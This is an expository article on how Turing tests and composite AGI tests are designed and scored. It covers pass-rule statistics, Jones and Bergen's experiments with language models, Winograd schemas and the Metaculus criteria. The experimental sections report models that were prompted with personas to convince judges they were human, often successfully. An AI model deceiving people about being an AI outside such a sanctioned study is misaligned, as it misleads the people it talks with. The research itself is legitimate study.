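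Suppose the judges rank a perfect imitator and the three foils at random, and each calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The imitator convinces at least two judges 84% of the time, but it passes the ranking part less often. Half the time its median rank is 3 or 4, which is always enough because two foils can't both have a higher median. A foil needs two top ranks for a median of 4, and the three judges give only three top ranks in total. A median of 2 is sometimes enough, which adds another 1/16. The imitator passes both parts with probability 9/16, or 56%.

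A session in the bet consists of at least three such trials, and the general rules don't explain how to combine them. A perfect imitator succeeds 92% of the time if one pass in three trials is enough, but only 18% of the time if it must pass all three. The committee will have to choose a rule before the final session, since the choice could affect the result more than the quality of the machine does.

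Barnett's rule is the most lenient of these. With five foils, 20% is one foil, so a judge counts in the AI's favour whenever they don't rank it last. A perfect imitator has a 5/6 chance of avoiding last place with each judge, and a 98% chance of avoiding it with at least two of four judges.

The table shows how the rules compare, assuming that the judges decide independently. For Barnett's rule, "fooling" a judge means avoiding last place.

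| Pass rule | Perfect imitator passes | Machine that fools each judge 20% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner silver, two of four judges | 69% | 18% |
| The same, but three of four judges | 31% | 3% |
| Kurzweil–Kapor, one trial | 56% | At most 10% |
| Barnett, five foils and four judges | 98% | 18% |

A machine can pass Barnett's test even if the experts are good at identifying it. A judge who guesses at random which of six candidates is the least human will pick the machine one time in six. If each of a hundred judges had a 40% chance of picking it, more than twice the rate of guessing, the machine would still pass 98% of the time, because more than half of the judges would usually choose a foil. The test sets strict conditions on time and expertise, but its pass rule requires much less than indistinguishability.

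Adding a foil can also make the test harder to pass. With five foils, 20% is one foil, so the AI must beat one. With six, 20% is 1.2 foils, so it must beat two, and a perfect imitator's chance with each judge falls from 83% to 71%. Samotsvety's rule requires half the judges to rate the AI above a third of the foils. With five foils, that means beating two, which gives a perfect imitator a 67% chance with each judge.

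Some leniency is justified because even a perfect imitator only matches the foils, so it often fails if the pass mark is exactly what chance would produce. Adding judges makes this worse. A perfect imitator fails 31% of the time when it must fool two of four judges, and 46% of the time when it must fool 50 of a hundred. A fairer test sets the mark somewhat below chance and uses many judges. If each of a hundred judges talks to one machine and one foil, and the machine must fool 40 of them, a perfect imitator passes 98% of the time, while a machine that fools each judge 30% of the time passes only 2% of the time. Such a test would be expensive, since two hours with each partner would add up to 400 hours of conversation, most of it with highly paid experts asking the questions.

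In practice, people have often used a lower pass mark of 30% of judges fooled. It comes from Turing's prediction for the year 2000 that the average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time. Turing didn't call this a pass mark, but TechNewsWorld treated 30% as the requirement for passing when it reported on the 2008 Loebner contest, in which a program called Elbot convinced a quarter of the judges in five-minute conversations.

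Metaculus's stronger question has no numerical pass mark. The system must be able to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough. As the Loebner figures show, one pass in front of a few judges is weak evidence of reliability, especially if developers can keep trying and announce only their successes.

### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

The bet is for $20,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, and the money goes to a charity the winner chooses. Kapor predicted that no machine would pass by 2029. Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the human brain by then and use what they learned to build programs that think like people. He based the date on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technologies such as computing improve exponentially.

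In his essay for the bet, Kapor argued that people's bodies, senses and emotions shape what they can think and talk about, so a computer without these would be unable to fool a clever judge who asked about human experience. He also doubted that a machine could acquire the necessary knowledge by reading, even if it scanned a whole library, because people learn mainly from experience and never write most of it down.

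Kapor's argument resembles French's objection about subcognitive questions, and Turney's experiment with web pages is evidence against part of it. Large language models have since learned to converse mostly from text, which Kapor thought would fail. Their developers did not need to reverse-engineer the brain, although Kurzweil expected that they would. Kapor could still be right that some gaps remain and that a judge with two hours will find them.

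In June 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. The persona excused the program's mistakes, much as paranoia had excused PARRY's. Kurzweil stood to gain from a pass but didn't accept this one. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he posted a transcript of his own conversation with the program, found the program lacking, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

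Kurzweil or a committee member can call for a session before 2029 if they raise the money for it, but the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, doesn't have to run more than two sessions before the final one. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have held or announced a two-hour test with expert judges. Metaculus' question about Barnett's test was still open in October 2025, as was Barnett's separate question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). At the start of 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposed another variant, the "Turing-AGI Test".

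The Loebner contest can no longer fill the gap because it ended after 2019, before anyone could enter a modern large language model for the silver medal. That year, the organisers replaced the usual judging with a public chatbot exhibition in Swansea, where visitors could see 17 systems and Mitsuku won for the fourth year in a row (AISB, 2019).

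## What Turing tests of language models have found

Since the Loebner contest ended, researchers have run Turing tests on large language models as controlled experiments, often with far more judges than the contest's four. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that in five-minute conversations, judges picked one language model as the human more often than they picked the real human. But the judges were students and paid volunteers, and most made small talk.

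### Five-minute games

Jones and Bergen, who first released their results in March 2025, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as a judge and four as the person being judged. The judge saw a split screen and exchanged typed messages with that person on one side and a machine on the other. After at most five minutes, the judge chose one of them as the human and explained why. Nobody told the judges whether they were right.

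This design is harder for a machine to pass than one in which the judge talks to only one partner, because the judge can compare the machine directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. In an earlier experiment with a single partner, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time.

The two main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. For comparison, the researchers added the older GPT-4o and a version of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. They gave some models only a basic prompt, with instructions to convince the judge in a Turing test that they were human and background such as recent news. They also told other models to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models.

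They analysed 1,023 of these games and later ran 396 more with a 15-minute limit. The table shows how often judges chose each machine as the human. If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, the machine would score about 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
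| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Even with the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both reached the overall 30% mark taken from Turing's forecast, but neither reached it against the undergraduates with that prompt.

Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, under which a model passes if judges do no better than chance. Judges who weren't paying attention would also do no better than chance, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check. Since judges identified the human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, most of them were evidently trying.

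If there are few games, a model can pass this way even when judges can tell it from a person more often than chance. The undergraduates chose LLaMa with the persona as the human in 49 of 108 games. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be from about 36% to 55%, so the judges' true accuracy could have been as high as 64%. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this problem, because judges chose it in 73% of games, far above chance.

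If judges couldn't distinguish GPT-4.5 from a person, they would pick it as the human about 50% of the time, not 73%. Reversing every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have made the judges right 73% of the time, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen answer that people also vary in how human they seem, and that one of two real people might regularly beat the other. They add that the people competing against GPT-4.5 might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for a person, but it doesn't show that the model would keep winning against judges who learned from their mistakes, because these judges never found out which of their verdicts were wrong.

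### What the judges asked

The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge sent about four to each partner. In 61% of games the judge made small talk about the partner's day, job or other personal details. In half, the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

Some of the most accurate judges typed nonsense or made odd remarks, and others tried to override the model's instructions. Weintraub had recommended using gibberish against his own program in 1991. Few judges tried either approach, and Jones and Bergen can't say whether the approaches worked or better judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least useful. The researchers think this is because the models have learned from a great deal of text about being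 in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Kapor had expected questions of this kind to defeat a computer.

Judges mostly explained their verdicts by citing the partner's writing style or how smoothly the conversation went. Their verdicts were more accurate when they relied on how directly the partner dealt with questions, or noticed that the partner didn't know something. Several judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. In all these cases, the judges were comparing the partner with their idea of how machines behave, which was out of date for GPT-4.5.

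The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific judges did. They were also more accurate with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions doesn't fully explain their advantage. It may have helped that the humans they had to distinguish from the models were also students, because the undergraduates could ask about campus lunch spots and current slang.

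In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". This fits what the judges did, since a judge who asks four friendly questions can learn that a model writes like a certain kind of young person, but almost nothing about how it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

### How much of the result is due to the persona

The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. This suggests an objection similar to Chollet's point about developers who "buy" skill for their systems. The researchers worked out what sort of person would convince a judge, and the model only had to play the part.

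Jones and Bergen reply that every machine needs instructions of some kind, and that a model without any would fail trivially by admitting that it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model instead of prompting it. Both points are fair, but they only show that the model can imitate a person once it knows what to do. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 knew that it was in a Turing test and knew the aim, but it did not do better than ELIZA to a statistically significant degree. Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that would take. Working this out unaided is closer to generality as Chollet defines it, because nobody has prepared the system for the problem.

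Jones and Bergen also argue that the model can't be winning by simple tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than at least half of the real people it is compared with. This would follow if judges relied on things that are hard to fake. But if they go by slang and typing errors, a model can win just by using more slang than the person.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes may be too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to keep talking for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. The conversations were nearly three times as long, with a median of 22 messages. The models given the persona, GPT-5 and LLaMa, again passed.

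Extra time may have helped judges a little. Among Prolific judges, LLaMa's score fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in 15-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. The number of games was modest, so either drop could be due to chance. LLaMa's overall score was 56% in both experiments, but only the longer games used Prolific judges exclusively. In the five-minute experiments, judges had also done better against LLaMa in games that lasted longer. Within the 15-minute games, however, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

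The longer games gave judges about 11 messages to each partner. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a machine fails on 2% of the questions a judge might ask. A judge who asks at random would see a failure 8% of the time with four questions and 20% of the time with 11. Nearly tripling the length of a conversation therefore helps a judge little if they don't know what to look for. A judge who knew the weak subject, where the machine fails a fifth of the time, would see a failure 59% of the time with four questions and 91% with 11.

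### Why earlier tests came out the other way

Other researchers had found language models easy to spot. According to Jones and Bergen, judges in earlier three-party tests of older models picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. One of these tests, published in January 2025, used GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit, and only one participant misidentified the model. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) reported a similar result for GPT-3.5-Turbo in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*. Their judges used a phone app to ask a person and the model between one and 20 questions, and identified the machine every time.

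The prompt may explain the difference, since the persona had a large effect on GPT-4.5. The models also improved, and GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o when both had the basic prompt. But neither explains why Jones and Bergen's judges took ELIZA, a 1960s program, for the human in 23% of games, while judges in the earlier experiments made that mistake less than 10% of the time against far better programs. The earlier judges must have been more careful, or had better conditions for spotting a machine.

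One of those conditions may be that judges can ask questions meant to expose the machine. Before their live test, Zhang and colleagues asked people to read finished conversations and say whether a given speaker was human. The readers recognised humans 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, an average of about 57%, which is not much better than guessing. ChatGPT 3.5 was harder to spot than most other models in that part of the study. When judges could choose their own questions and compare the answers side by side, a model of the same generation never fooled them. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the questioning may not explain the whole gap.

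Time seems a less likely explanation, because the longer games had a small effect. But no experiment has varied the model, prompt, time and judges one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### A test in Finnish

A model might pass a Turing test in English only because it has read so much English. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finland, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. To avoid writing a persona themselves, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human participants received and asked it to write a prompt for the imitator. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

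Thirty-six people completed the test, each playing as a judge and a foil at once. They could ask anything, with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges (47%) were right, 16 (44%) were wrong and three were undecided. The model therefore passed, contrary to the researchers' prediction. It had mostly written its own prompt, which partly answers the objection to Jones and Bergen's persona.

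With only 36 games, though, the test could have missed a fairly large difference. Segersven and Henttonen score the judges by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, so 0 means chance and 1 means always right. The judges scored 0.03, with a margin of error from about −0.30 to 0.36. At 0.36, they would be right about two-thirds of the time.

The researchers also asked for a verdict and a reason after every question. The table groups these 178 verdicts by what the judge relied on.

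| What the judge relied on | Share of verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 41% | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 33% | −0.35 |
| What language models are known to do well or badly | 14% | 0.29 |
| Knowledge of the partner's physical surroundings | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

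Judges who based their decision on language were wrong much more often than right. One asked what advice each partner would give their ten-year-old self, then decided which was human based on a missing comma and a colloquial word like "gonna". A judge who knows that language models can write slang on request wouldn't treat it as evidence of a human.

Judges who used what they knew about language models scored best. This somewhat supports Barnett's rule that judges should be experts, but the result rests on 24 verdicts and the statistical evidence is borderline. The categories are also rough, since the two researchers at first disagreed about how to categorize 39% of the verdicts.

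The games were long, but the judges asked only about five questions each. Only six of the 36 judges ever based a verdict on whether an answer was consistent with earlier ones, which an adversarial judge would check constantly. A test can therefore last over an hour with very little of the questioning that makes a long test useful.

Specialist knowledge may also help judges notice a lack of first-hand experience. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model got the facts and the slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. If that result holds up, Kapor and French were partly right about bodily experience, but judges need to share the experience to notice what the model's answers lack.

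### Speech, pictures and single words

Typed text hides many cues that could reveal a machine. In a spoken version of the test from February 2026, listeners judged human speakers to be human 86.7% of the time in English, and the best AI system only 37.8% of the time. A system may fail this version only because of how its voice sounds.

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), the final version of Zhang's study, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. It covers six tasks: writing captions for pictures, giving the first word that comes to mind, holding a conversation, naming colours, listing the objects in a picture, and predicting where people will look. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges.

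Most of these aren't Turing tests in the usual sense. In the earlier version of the study, a judge saw a single answer and decided whether it came from a person or a machine, without being able to ask anything else. On that version's word-association task, which is close to French's subcognitive questions, judges were right only about 53% of the time. But a single word gives a judge very little to go on, so the result doesn't show that the machines' associations matched people's.

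The earlier version also found almost no correlation between how well systems imitated people and how well they did on standard measures of performance. A program can label a picture correctly in a way no person would, or make the same mistakes as people. Because imitating people and being good at a task are different achievements, measuring each adds information to a composite test.

### AI systems as judges of humans and machines

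Researchers at Université Paris Cité used seven language models, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instead of people as judges in a Turing test. According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), each model could ask a hidden partner up to ten questions, and the partner was either one of 20 volunteers or an AI system. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the same seven models also served as the hidden AI partners, first with a short instruction to act human and then with a detailed persona of a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and makes occasional typing errors.

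The judges called nearly everyone human. They correctly recognised humans in 123 of 140 conversations, but caught only three of 49 machines with the short instruction and none of 49 with the persona. Their verdicts were right in 126 of 238 conversations, or 53%, while a judge who answered "human" every time would have scored 59%. In the games that Mitropolsky and colleagues ran between models, GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake and rejected most of the copies of itself.

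None of the models' lines of questioning worked well. ChatGPT mostly asked about feelings and memories, Claude about reasoning, and Mistral about hobbies. The three machines that failed had given suspiciously tidy, structured answers. With the persona, the answers no longer had this flaw and averaged 39 words, compared with the volunteers' 38. Qubit notes that the models date from around spring and summer 2025, so newer ones may judge better.

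Programs trained to tell machines from people do much better than people do. Zhang and colleagues used ten AI judges alongside the human ones, and in the earlier version of the study even simple trained programs clearly outperformed the human judges. *ИИ всё ещё не умеет убедительно имитировать человеческое общение* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an experiment with replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Trained classifiers could tell real replies from those of nine freely available language models 70–80% of the time, even after the researchers had tuned the models to imitate particular users. Emotional tone was the most persistent giveaway. Making a model's replies harder to detect also made them less like what the real person had said.

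The classifiers learned from a large set of examples labelled as human or machine, which most human judges in these studies didn't have. The examples showed which differences distinguish machines from people, while Jones and Bergen's judges had to rely on their assumptions. This suggests that people might also improve with practice and feedback. But an unusual emotional tone doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of ability, and a classifier that detects one can't ask a follow-up question to find out whether it does.

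### Conditions nobody has tried

These experiments meet some of the conditions in Barnett's rules. Judges talked freely with the machine in natural language, and the foils in Jones and Bergen's games tried to persuade the judges that they were human. GPT-4.5 beat its foil in 73% of games, which would also have satisfied Barnett's lenient pass rule.

The conditions missing from these live tests are mostly ones that would help the judge. None of the tests had experts on how AI systems fail question a current model for two hours, with expert foils to help them. Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate, but using chatbots often or reading about them is very different from studying their failures professionally. They suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, running games of an hour or more, rewarding correct verdicts, and letting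 judges practise with feedback. Researchers could test each of these changes separately, which would also help explain why the earlier tests produced such different results.

Such a test would need many games to be convincing. If experts could identify the human 60% of the time, an experiment the size of the Finnish one would have only about a one in three chance of detecting this. For an 80% chance, the organisers would need around 150 games. At two hours a game, that is 300 hours of expert questioning, even if each judge talked to both partners at once.

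## Choosing the criteria of a composite test

A convincing adversarial Turing test would take hundreds of hours of expert questioning and still reveal little about whether a system can learn a video game or build something from a diagram. A composite test covers such abilities with separate criteria, many of them easy to score. But developers know the criteria in advance, so the value of a pass depends heavily on the choice of criteria.

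### What makes a set informative

A criterion is useful if it rules out systems that could meet the other criteria without being general. For example, a developer can prepare a system for a fixed exam by training it on past papers, but that training won't help much in a conversation where the judge can raise any topic.

People also have to be able to meet the criterion, since a failure counts against a machine only where people succeed.

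Finally, success on one criterion shouldn't imply success on another. Suppose 30% of the systems that lack generality could pass a physics exam, and 30% could pass a chemistry exam. If the same systems pass each exam, 30% still pass both. If the two results are unrelated, only 9% do. In practice, the results of AI systems tend to rise together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found many capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train a system. Adding a second written exam, even in a new subject, therefore excludes fewer systems than it would if the results were unrelated.

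### The two Metaculus sets

The weaker Metaculus question, currently titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. The table lists its four criteria and those of the stronger question. Some choices have no stated reason, so the last column is partly inferred from the conditions attached to each criterion.

| Set | Criterion | Threshold | Shortcut it blocks |
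|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Turing test | Reliably passes a test of the Loebner silver type | Preparing only for fixed tasks |
| Weaker | Winograd schemas | 90% on a robust set | Relying on grammar or word association |
| Weaker | SAT mathematics | 75th percentile, working from images of the pages | Memorising past exams |
| Weaker | The video game Montezuma's Revenge | Explores all 24 rooms with under 100 hours of play | Buying skill with vast amounts of practice |
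| Stronger | Turing test | Reliably passes a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio | Getting through a short, friendly chat |
| Stronger | Model car | Assembles a 1:8 scale Ferrari from instructions | Handling only text, or repeating programmed movements |
| Stronger | MMLU, a set of exam questions | 90% on average and at least 75% in every subject | Excelling in some fields and knowing little about others |
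| Stronger | APPS, a set of programming problems | Solves 90% of interview-level problems with its first program | Submitting many programs until one works |

According to Metaculus, a typical college-educated person could easily complete everything in the weaker set. That is doubtful for the SAT, the American university admissions exam, because three-quarters of the students who take it score below the required 75th percentile. The stronger set only has to be "completable by at least some humans", and it isn't clear that any one person could complete all of it. Few people know enough law, medicine and physics for MMLU and can also program at the required level. Andy Matuschak, who writes about tools for thinking, considers Metaculus's criteria closer to a weak superintelligence than to AGI.

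### Winograd schemas and common sense

In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with questions about what pronouns refer to. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers developed his idea and how language models later beat the test.

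A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published the first example in 1972. The two sentences have the same grammar, so grammar can't explain why the answer changes. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as always picking the nearest noun is right half the time.

Levesque's rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve from the meanings of single words or from which words often occur together. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. A question about whether a racing car or a school bus was going fast is also unsuitable, since "fast" occurs more often with "racing car".

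With these shortcuts excluded, the trophy example seemed to require the common-sense knowledge that an object won't fit into a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. Other schemas involved stacking sacks of food, seeing past a pillar, or feeling ungrateful towards someone who paid for one's education. People answered about 92% of such questions correctly. The schemas were also meant to sound so natural that readers wouldn't notice the ambiguity.

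### How language models met the benchmark

The only Winograd contest took place in 2016. The best of six systems answered 58% of 60 pronoun questions correctly, and most of the others did no better than chance. Scientific American (2017) reported that researchers regarded 90% as a pass.

Language models then improved very quickly. On a standard set of 273 sentences, one model scored 64% in 2018. In May 2019 Kocijan's group reached 72.5% by training a model further on pronoun problems, and by November another group had reached 90.1%. A language model can answer a schema by replacing the pronoun with each candidate noun and choosing the version it rates as more probable.

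In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, one of the organisers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, that it would produce clever techniques for schemas without any progress in understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

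Davis could write only about three good schemas an hour, so the collection stayed small, and 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. A program can correctly choose the roof because people often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees.

*WinoGrande* (2019) was an attempt to fix this with about 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers. The researchers used a program to filter out sentences with statistical giveaways. People scored 94% on the filtered set, and the best model scored 79.1%. The weaker Metaculus question opened two months after a model had reached 90% on the original sentences, so it required a "robust version" and gave WinoGrande as an example.

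Models soon did well on the harder version too. In 2021, one with extra training on WinoGrande and other common-sense tasks scored just over 91%. Kocijan and colleagues also found that many of the filtered sentences broke Levesque's rules. More than half no longer had a twin, and in one, the reader had to decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square even though the tablecloths had already been described as square.

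A specialised system met the criterion before general-purpose models did. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples in its prompt.

### What the Winograd criterion taught

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that they were wrong to assume that, because people use common sense to resolve pronouns, a machine would need it too. People had made a similar mistake about chess, but this one is more surprising because pronouns are part of ordinary speech and the test's rules were written to exclude tricks.

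They draw two further lessons. First, the schemas covered too few subjects. They hardly mention ethics, knitting or farming, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown how a system reasons about these. Second, tests that are easy to mark tend to be inconclusive. Levesque's group didn't ask for explanations because there was no clear way to grade them, and models that chose the right noun later proved poor at recognising the right explanation for the choice. Metaculus partly addresses this by requiring that a system be able to explain its answer to a schema.

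The 90% threshold is also close to what people manage. Someone who has a 92% chance of answering each question correctly will still score below 90% on a hundred questions about 18% of the time. A higher threshold would have excluded many people, so there was little room to make the criterion harder by raising it.

This history shows that a Winograd score was poor evidence of common sense when models first met the benchmark, but it doesn't show that current models lack common sense. Kocijan's group wrote about systems that now look primitive, and much of the critical evidence came from models with extra training on pronoun tasks. Gary Marcus, one of Kocijan's co-authors and a well-known critic of language models, also worked on *A Definition of AGI*, which gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for common sense.

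### The mathematics exam

The SAT criterion requires a score equivalent to 600 out of 800 in 2016. The system has to work from images of the pages, so nobody can make the exam easier by typing out the equations and describing the figures. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams but may contain any number of other mathematics problems, which limits contamination while still letting the system learn mathematics. The limit on SAT exams is hard to check because old exams circulate online and developers rarely publish their training data.

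The mathematics should no longer be an obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 four points out of ten for mathematical ability and GPT-5 all ten. Their questions include calculus, which the SAT doesn't test. The images may be harder, since GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes reading charts and mentally rotating shapes.

The Montezuma's Revenge criterion limits practice more directly, by capping the hours a system can spend playing the game. It is the only criterion in either set that explicitly requires the system to learn a task during the test.

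### A model car

Metaculus's assembly criterion requires a system to assemble a Ferrari 312 T4 model of the kind sold around 2021, or an equivalent model. The system gets suitable robotic hardware and human-readable instructions, and it must work autonomously.

To assemble a model kit, a system has to match each drawing to a part in a pile, turn the part the right way round, and press hard enough to fit it without breaking it. It also has to notice a crooked piece before covering it with another. By contrast, engineers can program a robot in a car factory to pick up each part from a known position and put it in the same place every time.

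Assembly is also the criterion least likely to follow from success on the other three. A language model could be trained on every published manual and still lack the control to tighten a tiny screw. A system that understands the task might also fail because its robotic hands are imprecise. Metaculus provides for "appropriate actuators", but someone has to decide which actuators are appropriate and what counts as a satisfactory car.

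As of October 2026, nobody appears to have announced that a general-purpose AI system has built this model from its instructions. A single success would be enough, as with the question's Turing test.

### Exams in 57 subjects

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks developed with colleagues, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four possible answers. Metaculus requires an average score of 90% and at least 75% in every subject.

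The minimum for each subject matters because the test is meant to measure breadth, and an average can hide large gaps. A system that scored 96% in 50 subjects and 50% in the other seven would still average just over 90%.

The minimum also makes the result sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong for 30% of the questions in one subject, a system that knew all the right answers would score about 70% in that subject and fail the whole criterion, even though its average across 57 subjects would fall by only half a percentage point.

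By 2025 several developers had reported averages above 90%. Developers usually publish only the average, so it is harder to tell whether their models also reach 75% in every subject. Other evidence from that year also suggests that broad factual knowledge is no longer a serious obstacle. GPT-5 scored nine out of ten for general knowledge in *A Definition of AGI*, losing its only point on culture.

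### Programming problems

Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues describe the benchmark for the programming criterion in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021). They collected 10,000 problems from websites where people practise programming and divided them equally between training and testing. Of the 5,000 test problems, 3,000 are at the "interview" level, which lies between introductory exercises and competition problems.

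A system reads a problem described in ordinary English and writes a complete program. The benchmark then runs the program on a set of inputs and checks the outputs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that "strict accuracy" counts only programs that pass every check, so a program that passes nine out of ten gets no credit.

Metaculus also counts only the first program a system writes for each problem. A system with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt would have an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. The rule prevents a developer from presenting success after repeated attempts as reliable skill.

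Automatic checks can pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a high rate of false positives on APPS, where many incorrect programs pass because the checks don't expose their mistakes. A correct program can also fail because it runs too slowly.

Running the whole test set is expensive, so some researchers use a sample. *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) used 180 interview-level problems. If a system solved 90% of those, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 86% and 94%. With all 3,000 problems, the range would shrink to about 89% to 91%. Anyone claiming that a system has met the threshold should therefore test it on the full set or show that it scored well above the threshold on a sample.

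Researchers still use APPS in 2026, but they usually want other evidence as well. *ARIADNE* (2026), which presents a system for writing competition programs, used it with three other benchmarks. One of them, CodeContests+, has better checks than the benchmark it replaced, and another, LiveCodeBench, keeps adding newly released problems to reduce contamination. APPS has neither advantage, as its set of public problems has been fixed since 2021.

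### Starting from a theory of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks's two benchmarks make up half of the stronger Metaculus set, but this paper takes its criteria from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. If people who remember long lists of words also tend to remember long lists of numbers, for example, both tests probably draw on the same ability.

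The result is ten domains, each worth up to ten points. The table shows the scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and probability | 4 | 10 |
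| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
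| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5's scores are very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Neither Metaculus set of criteria tests this kind of memory directly. Users can partly make up for the missing memory by putting all relevant documents into the prompt, which uses the model's working memory instead. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they become too expensive and unreliable for work that builds up over days or weeks.

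Choosing criteria from a theory makes it harder to leave out an ability by accident, or to pick only tasks that current systems do well on or only tasks they do badly on. The researchers also define tasks instead of fixed sets of questions, so an examiner can write new questions or reword old ones. This reduces contamination, but two examiners may then give the same system different scores.

The theory comes from studies of people, and its groupings may not hold for machines. In people, a few memory tests can represent memory as a whole because those who do well on some usually do well on the others. A language model might do well on those few and badly on others that people find no harder. The table is a reason for caution, since hardly any healthy adult could solve calculus problems but remember nothing from the day before.

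### A contest with many events

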